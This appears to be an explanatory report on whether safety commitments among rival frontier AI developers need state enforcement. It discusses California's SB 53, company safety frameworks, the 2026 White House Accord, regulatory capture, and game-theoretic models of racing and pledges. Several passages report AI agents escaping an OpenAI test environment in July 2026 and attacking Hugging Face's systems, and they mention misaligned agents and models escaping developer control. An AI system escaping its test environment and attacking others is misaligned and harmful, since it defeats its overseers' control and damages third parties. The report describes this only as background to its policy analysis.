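# Government enforcement as the backstop for commitments among rival AI developers

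## Promises between rival AI developers and what the state could add

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and since 2023 they have publicly promised to take safety measures such as testing new models for dangerous abilities before release and letting outsiders check some of the work. No law required most of these promises when the companies made them. The companies also compete for the same customers, staff and investors, so each has a reason to check whether its rivals are keeping their promises before it spends more time and money on keeping its own. Many people, including some who run these companies, have concluded that such promises need government enforcement.

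### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, have heavier duties. Computing power is only a rough proxy for capability, and any fixed threshold will become outdated, so the statute requires a state department to advise every year on whether the definitions still cover the right companies.

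SB 53 covers the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped someone build a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Nothing on that scale has happened. But the law firm Holland & Knight reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the promises made in the autumn of 2026 were a response to that event.

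A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework" for the same thing. The core of a framework is an if-then rule in which the developer promises a specific response if a model crosses a capability threshold. In a hypothetical example from Holland & Knight, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment checks (tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend) before anyone develops it further or releases it. Holland & Knight wrote this as a rule rivals might agree on together, but a single company's framework has the same structure. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*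 describes as adding safeguards as models reach specified capability and risk thresholds.

Frameworks also cover matters such as who reviews the test results before a launch and how the company protects a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. All of this was voluntary at first. The company decided where to set the threshold and how hard to test for it, and it could rewrite the framework whenever it liked.

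### How a promise comes to depend on rivals

A framework on its own is a promise to the public. It becomes a *reciprocal commitment* when a developer makes or keeps it on the understanding that its rivals do the same. Developers usually want this assurance for commercial reasons. If a company finds a month before launch that its model has crossed a threshold, it has to delay, and a less careful competitor can take its customers in the meantime. Breaking a shared promise while others keep it is called *defection*.

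A company can create a reciprocal commitment by matching a rival's promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed his company to taking in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check whether a developer follows its stated practices. He made the promise unilaterally and called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. According to Outlook India, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI would adopt the idea too. No document links the two promises, so if OpenAI removed its evaluators, Anthropic's promise would still stand as worded, though Anthropic would have one less reason to keep it.

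A developer can also make its promise conditional on its rivals' conduct. It might say, for example, "we will hold this model back for as long as no competitor has released one equally capable." This condition protects a careful company from losing its market to a careless one. But a single defection can free all the others from their promises, and each company has to guess what its rivals have built, which they have strong reasons to keep secret. A promise can also be written to take effect only once enough rivals have signed up.

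Rivals can also sign one text together. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the text almost in full. Signing together solves the problem of who goes first, but it doesn't settle what the other signatories may do if one of them stops honoring the commitment.

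What a promise covers matters at least as much as how it came about. Anthropic's promise to have evaluators inside the company is worth something even if no rival matches it, because they can find Anthropic's mistakes whatever OpenAI does. A promise to slow down is much harder to keep alone, because a company that slows while its rivals continue at full speed loses its position and may barely delay more dangerous models. Amodei's plan reflects this difference. Anthropic takes on the evaluators by itself, but he treats limits on the pace of progress as a matter for companies across the democratic countries and says some forms of that coordination "will require government support". The case for enforcement should therefore be stronger for promises about pace than for promises about inspection.

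### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Even without government enforcement, a company that breaks its promises may lose staff and customers, and its rivals may drop their own promises in retaliation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example of social pressure from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's good influence, and outsiders can't easily check it, but the mechanism is plausible.

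A *backstop* is state enforcement that stands behind a promise and acts when reputation and rivals' reactions fail to secure it. How much a backstop matters is the point in dispute, and the claim comes in two strengths:

- The strong form: reciprocal commitments between AI developers can be stable only if the state enforces them.
- The weak form: state enforcement makes such commitments more stable than they would otherwise be.

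A promise is "stable" here if companies keep it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, for instance when a competitor is about to release a better model. A promise that nobody has yet had a reason to break is poor evidence of whether such promises are stable.

The two forms need different evidence. One promise between close competitors that lasted for years under real commercial pressure, without state backing, would seriously weaken the strong form, because that form is about what is possible. The weak form would survive that counterexample because it compares promises with and without enforcement. Evidence that enforcement makes no difference, or that it backfires, would count against it. Backfiring is plausible, since a company that expects the state to hold it to its published policy may publish a vaguer one.

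People in the public debate don't often specify which form they mean. In the Los Angeles Times report *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the White House Accord "is no substitute for hard law", and Sarah Myers West of the nonprofit AI Now said the self-regulatory approach has consistently "failed to work". Both remarks are close to the strong form, though a record of failure doesn't show that success is impossible. Amodei is nearer the weak form. He wants legislation, but in a passage that The Indian Express reproduced in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that laws take time and that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in parallel. Juan Londono (2026) takes a view that is hard to hold if the strong form is right. In *The Joint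 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, he welcomed the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, while noting that it leaves questions open.

A different objection to self-regulation is easy to confuse with this one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A person could be confident that the companies would keep their promises to each other and still object that a few executives had no business choosing the terms. Karpf's question is about who has the right to decide, while the strong and weak forms are only about whether the promises last.

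### Four ways the state can back a promise

Saying that the state should back up developers' promises can mean several different things. Suppose, for example, that two rival developers each pledge to let outside evaluators test every new model before release.

Most directly, the government can *set the rule itself*, imposing a duty on every developer in scope, whether or not that developer ever promised anything. SB 53 does this for accidents by requiring frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. A similar rule on outside testing would bind both rivals in the example and any third company in scope that had never made the pledge. But lawmakers would have to know what a good test looks like and keep that knowledge current, which is difficult if model generations are weeks apart, as Robinson said.

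With *enforcing the company's own text*, the developer writes the standard and the state holds the developer to it. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. So if one of the two rivals put firm language about outside testing in its framework and the other used vague language, the state could hold the first to much more. Either could also amend its framework later, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

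A narrower option is *punishing false statements about compliance*. SB 53 forbids a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the promise had no other legal backing, either rival could lawfully skip the evaluators as long as it didn't claim to have used them. A penalty for lying still helps a reciprocal commitment, because each company's willingness to keep the promise depends on what it believes the other is doing, and the penalty makes the other's public statements better evidence.

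Finally, the state could *permit or convene the agreement*. The government convened the White House Accord by bringing the companies together, and the president signed alongside them. Permission matters because rivals who agree to produce less risk violating American competition law. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output, and that if the court found no other purpose in it, the safety rationale would probably not be an adequate defense. An *antitrust waiver*, legal permission for competitors to make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid, would remove that risk. Amodei raises the possibility in a footnote to his September essay. The two rivals in the example don't obviously need a waiver, since each can give evaluators access without consulting the other. They might well need one if they agreed that neither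 would release a model until both had passed evaluation.

Permitting or convening carries no penalty for breaking the promise, so neither is a backstop in the sense above, however prominent the government's role. If developers keep their promises under pressure when the state has only convened them, that counts against the strong form, even though a president attended. Convening can lead to something firmer, as the Accord's signatories acknowledged when they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

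### The main events, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks.
- September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
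- September 2026: President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September.
- November 2026: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported, that the company had misled and endangered the public.

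## The companies' own case: safety policies as drafts of law, and calls to regulate every developer

Some developers asked for government enforcement before any American state could provide it. In 2023 Anthropic and the researchers advising it described the first safety frameworks as trial versions of a future law. Executives at several companies have also directly asked governments for rules that would bind their competitors. Most of the people who made these arguments stood to gain or lose by the result, so it helps to look at what the same companies did when legislators proposed an actual bill.

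### A company policy as a first draft

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It put the models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models reached a level before the safeguards for that level were in place.

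In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would leave other companies' AI models out of the comparison when it measured how much risk a model added, so that a competitor's dangerous product could not excuse an equally dangerous one of its own. On this point, Anthropic's commitment did not depend on what its rivals did.

Anthropic (2023) still wanted other frontier labs to adopt the same standard, and hoped when announcing the policy that this would lead to a "race to the top". If nobody may train the next model until the safeguards are ready, the company that solves the safeguards first can also sell the next model first, so competition gives companies a reason to do safety work. But this only works if rivals have bound themselves too, because otherwise the quickest way to the next model is to skip the safeguards.

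Six weeks later, at the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Amodei called such policies a "prototype" for regulation and said Anthropic did not intend them as a substitute (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He didn't want governments to copy his company's text into law, since it was a first attempt and probably wrong in places. He hoped companies would improve on each other's versions while governments took the best parts and used them to build testing and auditing regimes. Anthropic kept to this position, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists "exportable" among the qualities that good risk governance should have.

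### The route from one company to a statute

The idea came from outside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and then went by the name ARC Evals, developed it with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Holden Karnofsky, who helped them, later gave the fullest account of how a company's rule might become law, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The route has roughly four steps:

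1. One company writes the rule. If a model can give that kind of coaching, the company won't release it until determined users reliably fail to get the help out of it, and won't even store it until terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.
2. The company learns how to test for the ability. The ideal experiment would have novices actually build and release a weapon, so testers need substitutes. They can ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive, or they can give the model biology questions. A model that does worse on the questions than a person without AI help is probably a long way from the threshold.
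3. Other companies adopt similar rules, and outsiders compare them and look for holes.
4. Standards bodies and auditors settle on the parts that work, and legislators make those parts compulsory.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) adds that the staff who had run the tests would be valuable hires for regulators. METR also expected outsiders to demand more of companies than the companies had imposed on themselves, which matters for the question of self-interest below.

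Karnofsky thought in September 2024 that regulation might be possible in "two or so years", after formal standards had begun to appear. California moved faster, and Newsom signed SB 53 about twelve months later. Legislators adopted the form of the companies' safety policies but left the content to the companies, because there was no mature standard to write into the law.

Amodei gives a rather discouraging account of what the prototype taught in a footnote to his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He reports that if Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the likely result is that items of little importance take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95% is surely a figure of speech, but the admission is useful because it comes from the company with the longest experience of such a policy. A legislature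 would also find it much harder than a company to rewrite its list. This counts in favor of a trial period before legislating, and against putting detailed requirements in a statute at all.

### Why the promoters expected voluntary policies to fall short

The people who designed these policies said from early on that they wouldn't be enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023) argued that some developers would never adopt a policy and that those that did would lack adequate oversight. He also thought the public should insist on more safety than a developer would choose for itself. He estimated that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten, but accepted that people could still reasonably object to a private company running a 1% risk of human extinction.

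Karnofsky thought nobody should expect a voluntary commitment to stop companies from racing towards a large commercial opportunity. He also expected any given level of capability to become cheaper over time, which brings in new developers. Newcomers are a serious problem for reciprocal commitments in particular. Even if every current frontier developer kept its word, each newcomer would have promised nothing, and the others' promises would achieve less.

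Both METR and Karnofsky therefore allowed an escape clause. In Karnofsky's version, a company may stop following its policy if a developer that ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model. METR set stricter conditions. The company must first have tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and it must tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite also made pausing depend on the size of its lead over competitors.

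A clause like this makes the promise reciprocal. With a government backstop, the condition for using the clause would never arise, because the state could stop any developer that refused to take part. An essay from the same period, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, calls such a clause a "white knight clause" and argues that it defeats the commitment, since every company believes it is one of the good ones. The essay proposes instead that each developer promise strict measures that take effect once all other large developers have promised the same, with reliable enforcement and government approval of the exception to competition law. A company could sign that at little risk, because it would have no obligations until its rivals were bound.

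Karnofsky admitted that regulation might have a similar weakness, since enforcement that reaches only some developers could hold back the responsible ones while the irresponsible rush ahead. The case for a backstop therefore depends on how much of the field it covers. These writers were also predicting from incentives, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody had yet seen a framework come under real pressure. Their pessimism still deserves some weight because they were promoting the policies at the time and had no obvious reason to disparage them.

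### Whether voluntary policies delay legislation

A legislator who hears that companies already test their models may conclude that a law can wait. METR edited its page a month after publishing it because some early readers worried it would seem to present safety policies as a good substitute for regulation.

*Risk Management Done Wrong* objects more specifically that companies would probably lobby for a weak version of the policies, arguing that anything stronger was unrealistic. Policymakers would struggle to tell a weak version from a strong one, because the policies contained no numerical limits on risk. When Anthropic called an event "unlikely", for example, it didn't say whether it meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. There would also be little time to correct a bad law before the models became dangerous. The paper asks for evidence of any industry that raised its standards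 within five years of a weak start, and notes that aviation took decades and a long series of crashes.

Christiano disagreed, saying he would have serious reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He expected them to help by giving regulators information about what is practical and by making it respectable to say that serious precautions may be necessary, though he added that he wasn't an expert on policy. He also thought that in the settings where he had promoted voluntary policies, the likely alternative was less action rather than a strict law. A commenter on the critical essay argued that legislators would get many more chances to act as AI became more important to the economy, so a weak first law needn't be the last.

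Three years later there is some evidence for each side. California's SB 53 looks a lot like the weak law that the critic feared. But the commenter was right that more chances would come. Amodei lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 alongside SB 53 as transparency laws that Anthropic supported, and by mid-2026 he was asking for something stricter. It is much harder to say whether legislation would have come sooner without the voluntary policies. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill, in September 2024, the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models. He did not claim that the companies were already doing enough. The simple form of the objection, that voluntary promises lead the state to do nothing, hasn't come true in California, but the promises may well have lowered the standard that legislators ask for.

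### What executives asked for, and how their companies treated real bills

The best-known early request came from Altman, who told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses.

OpenAI was less enthusiastic about the rules legislators wrote. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models like its own as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol, follow it and submit to yearly outside audits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the measure could drive talent out of California and that the federal government should handle these risks.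 A year later OpenAI asked Newsom to count a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. After Newsom signed SB 53, the company welcomed the law as a step towards harmony with federal policy.

OpenAI changed its position on California law, but the law had also changed, since SB 53 does not require outside audits. In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This was close to what Altman had asked for in 2023. The company has fairly consistently preferred a federal rule that didn't yet exist to a state rule that was about to pass. There is a respectable argument for one national standard, but the pattern also suits a company that wants to support regulation while delaying having to comply with it.

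Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, a few days after OpenAI opposed it. He said it was a tough call and that he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years. The bill would probably have imposed obligations on his own company, xAI. But he was also in a bitter legal dispute with OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so it is hard to infer much from his support. At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

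Amodei has asked for binding rules for about as long as Altman has. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted to the same Senate subcommittee two months after Altman appeared there, recommended a "testing and auditing regime", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. He was more hesitant about SB 1047, which offered something similar. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred, the part closest to a backstop. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. That November, he told a San Francisco audience that testing should be mandatory for all AI companies, including his own, but that "we also need to be really careful about how we do it", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed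 for AI Models* (2024).

His June 2026 essay explains the hesitation and then drops it. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, people could see that AI might become dangerous but not in what form, and a law written then could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. So Anthropic supported transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for better ones later. He thinks the evidence has now arrived, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, turned out to pose serious risks to cybersecurity. He proposes to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks:

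- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated AI research that speeds up the other three

The government could then block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Either a government agency or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects could do the testing. The power to block would cover only these four risks, with protections against political favoritism.

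The June essay is mostly about danger to the public. Amodei made the argument about unwilling rivals directly in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The Indian Express reports that he had become more worried because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents could already do. He thought such agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

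The argument about coverage is a good one, but it shows only that voluntary promises leave gaps, not that the companies that made promises would break them. Karnofsky's remarks about commercial pressure come closer to supporting that second claim than anything in Amodei's two essays.

### The charge of self-interest

President Trump answered the September essay within three days by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the economist George Stigler had addressed the question in 1971. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, a result economists call *regulatory capture*.

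A company can profit from a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a safety rule adds *c* to a large company's cost per unit sold, and adds so much to its rivals' costs that they raise their prices or leave the market. The large company can then raise its own price by some amount *p*. If *p* is greater than *c*, it earns more on each sale than it did before the rule. Fixed costs make this easier. If testing costs $30 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $30 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $300 million.

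Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules can be popular. Laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who objected to drinking and supplied the public reasons for the laws, and of bootleggers, who sold more when the legal shops were shut. In AI, safety researchers would be the Baptists and the established developers the bootleggers, but the two groups are unusually hard to separate. For instance, Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The American Conservative reports that he now works at Anthropic.

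In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear as part of a regulatory capture strategy and harming start-ups in the process. The American Conservative argues that strict rules would impose burdens that only rich, established companies could bear. The rules might also hold back open models, it argues, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use and which may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. A commenter on Christiano's post had made a similar point in 2023, saying that companies were inventing their own style of risk management and then lobbying governments to enforce it.

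Other critics fear the reverse. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the September proposals may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation, just as pressure for it was growing in Congress, and leave oversight with a body that the industry runs. A self-interested company might want heavy duties for its rivals in one place and friendly inspectors for itself in another, but it is hard to see how a single provision could both stifle newcomers with regulation and fend regulation off.

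The companies usually reply by pointing to thresholds. After Sacks's remarks, Amodei cited SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The legal-affairs site Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. A threshold answers the complaint about small start-ups well, because the developer with $300 million in my example above would escape most of the cost. It does less for a company that has just passed the threshold. If that company had revenue of $600 million, the same testing bill would take 5% of it.

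The companies also say that the rules would cost them money. Under the June proposal, the government could block Anthropic's next model, and because dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, the leading developer would often be the first to wait. But if limits on the pace of progress slow every frontier company by the same amount, none of them loses customers to another and their ranking stays the same. Cartels restrict output in much the same way, and they can work without hurting small rivals. The American Conservative's word "cartel" therefore fits the pace limits of September better than the testing regime of June.

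None of this shows whether the rules are a good idea. The bootleggers' profits are not evidence of whether Sunday closing reduced drinking. Likewise, whether promises between AI developers need enforcement depends on how companies behave under competition, regardless of who points it out. Motive matters more when an audience has to take a company's word for something. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack itself, so nobody has to rely on Amodei's account of it. But his estimate that something far worse is six to twelve months away is a forecast from an interested party, and outsiders have much less to check it against.

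### Signs of capture in a proposal

The details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than guesses about its author's motives. Four of them seem especially telling.

- How much the rule would change for the company proposing it. SB 53 mostly asked Anthropic to go on publishing a framework that it had published since 2023, so its support for the bill was cheap. Supporting a power to block releases is potentially much more expensive. The prototype argument carries a risk here, because a law that legislators draft from one company's policy gives that company a head start on compliance.
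- Who chooses and pays the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky co-founded. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its fee has a reason to go easy on it, and the direct payment looks like the bigger problem of the two.
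- Whether restrictions on competitors go further than the safety argument does. Karnofsky explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which is a real reason not to publish the weights of a model that could help build a weapon. It is no reason to restrict open models that are nowhere near that threshold, and a proposal that did so would look like protection for closed ones.
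- Whether the proposal includes *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. A company facing strict state laws can gain a great deal from a weak national one that replaces them. Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 sets a minimum and opposes broad preemption, according to Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI's letters of 2024 and 2025 leaned the other way, towards letting federal arrangements stand in for California's.

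## What game theory says about promises without an enforcer

Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and they have worked out in some detail when rivals will keep a promise that nobody enforces.

Suppose two developers have each pledged to hold back a new model until outside evaluators finish testing it. Each can keep the pledge or break it, and the table gives their payoffs in points. A point could be a fixed amount of profit.

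| | Rival keeps | Rival breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps | 6 each | 1 for the developer, 9 for the rival |
| Developer breaks | 9 for the developer, 1 for the rival | 3 each |

If only one developer breaks the promise, it reaches the market first and takes most of it. If both break it, neither gains a lead and both sell a less reliable product. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to calculate exactly how much enforcement a promise needs.

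### One round, with and without a penalty

Suppose the developers choose once, at the same time, whether to keep the promise. Breaking it earns a developer 9 instead of 6 if its rival keeps it, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival breaks it. So both break it and get 3 each, although both could have had 6. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept the promise. Trust doesn't help here, because a developer gains 3 points by breaking the promise if it is certain its rival will keep it, compared with 2 if it is certain the rival will break it.

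A state that fines developers for breaking their pledges changes these payoffs. The *expected penalty* is the chance *p* that the state catches and punishes a breach, multiplied by the size *F* of the penalty. Breaking alone is then worth 9 − *pF*, and keeping is the best reply to a rival that keeps if *pF* is at least 3. Against a rival that breaks, keeping is worth 1 and breaking is worth 3 − *pF*, so an expected penalty of 2 is enough. If *p* is 0.3, deterring a developer from breaking its pledge when its rival keeps requires a penalty of 10, which is more than the entire payoff from breaking alone. If better inspection raised *p* to 0.6, a penalty of 5 would be enough.

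If the expected penalty is between 2 and 3, each developer wants to break its promise only if the other keeps its own. At 2.5, for example, breaking against a keeper earns 6.5, which still beats the 6 from keeping, but breaking against a breaker earns 0.5, which is less than the 1 from keeping. The developers can settle into a pattern in which one breaks and the other keeps. The one that keeps earns 1 point instead of the 3 it would have earned with no enforcement, so a weak penalty can leave the more careful company worse off than no penalty.

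*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which developers choose how much safety to give up, instead of simply keeping or breaking a pledge. Each of *n* teams has a random skill between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity" *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

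If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity *e* in the two-team case removes the risk.

More surprisingly, the risk with two teams in this example rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's skill, because the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. But the model has one round and no regulator, so a team can use what it learns about its rival only to decide how much safety to give up, not to respond to what the rival did.

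### Repeated play and retaliation

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to the other's earlier breach. Suppose both keep their pledges until either one breaks its pledge, and then both break them in every later round. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation a *grim trigger*. A developer that breaks first gains 3 points now (9 instead of 6) and loses 3 points in each later round (3 instead of 6).

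Let *w* be how much a point in the next round is worth to a developer today. Keeping the pledge forever is worth 6/(1 − *w*), and breaking it is worth 9 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good if *w* is at least (9 − 6)/(9 − 3), or 0.5. Two developers that value a point in the next round at least half as much as a point in this one can therefore hold each other to the pledge without a regulator or court. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, if that claim is about every possible promise between rivals.

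AI developers may not meet the conditions, though. The weight *w* depends on patience and on the chance of a next round. If a developer discounts the future by 10% a round and the contest has a 20% chance of ending each round, *w* is 0.72 and the pledge holds. If that chance is 50%, *w* falls to 0.45 and the pledge fails.

The problem gets worse if a breach can end the contest. Suppose a lone breach has a probability *x* of giving the breaker a lead so large that it earns 9 in every later round, whatever its rival does. The pledge now holds only if developers give future rounds a weight of at least 0.5/(1 − *x*). That is 0.67 when *x* is a quarter and 1 when *x* is a half, and no developer with any impatience or doubt about the future can reach 1. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, similarly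 noted that rapid progress might make responsible development more like a one-shot game than a repeated one, which would weaken the reasons to cooperate.

Retaliation also requires the rival to notice the breach. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the breaker collects 9 points twice before anyone responds, and the necessary weight rises to 0.71, or to 0.79 if it stays hidden for three. A breach that nobody ever discovers brings no retaliation, so even a very patient developer would commit it. This is a realistic worry for a testing pledge, because a company can cut a test short without outsiders being able to tell.

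A state also has trouble detecting breaches, but it can make up for a low *p* with a larger *F*, at least until the fine exceeds what the company can pay. The worst rivals can do is break the pledge forever, which lowers the offender's payoff by 3 points a round. Unlike a fine, this punishment also destroys the pledge, and one false alarm is enough to trigger it. Askell and colleagues mention that some forgiveness can prevent this, but forgiveness makes breaking the pledge more attractive. If the developers go back to keeping the pledge after two rounds of retaliation, the necessary weight rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

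*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-maximizing AI firms would slow down without government intervention. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can threaten to race forever if either speeds up. Provided the risk stays below a certain ceiling, that threat keeps both at the pace of safety research exactly when each would earn at least as much from keeping that pace forever as from racing forever. The result is optimistic because firms in the basic model see each other's progress and respond immediately, so a firm that speeds up gains almost nothing before its rival reacts.

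The same paper then considers firms that can keep a new model secret until release. A firm can then race unseen, and it keeps the lead it built even after its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can survive only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay, which supports the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026. But the evaluators would have to tell the rival how advanced the firm's internal models are. The job Amodei described, checking that a company follows its own stated practices, wouldn't be enough.

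Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is less optimistic about inspection. In that model, verification slows the race during development but makes it unstable near the end, when a developer can abandon its commitments and try to finish first. Evaluators may be most useful while developers still appear far from finishing.

### When breaking alone doesn't pay

The single-round game changes if a developer that breaks its promise alone earns 5 instead of 9, perhaps because customers are wary of a model that no independent party has tested. If its rival keeps the promise, a developer now earns 6 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If the rival breaks the promise, the developer still earns 3 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. This is an *assurance game*, in which each party prefers to keep the promise as long as it is confident that the other will.

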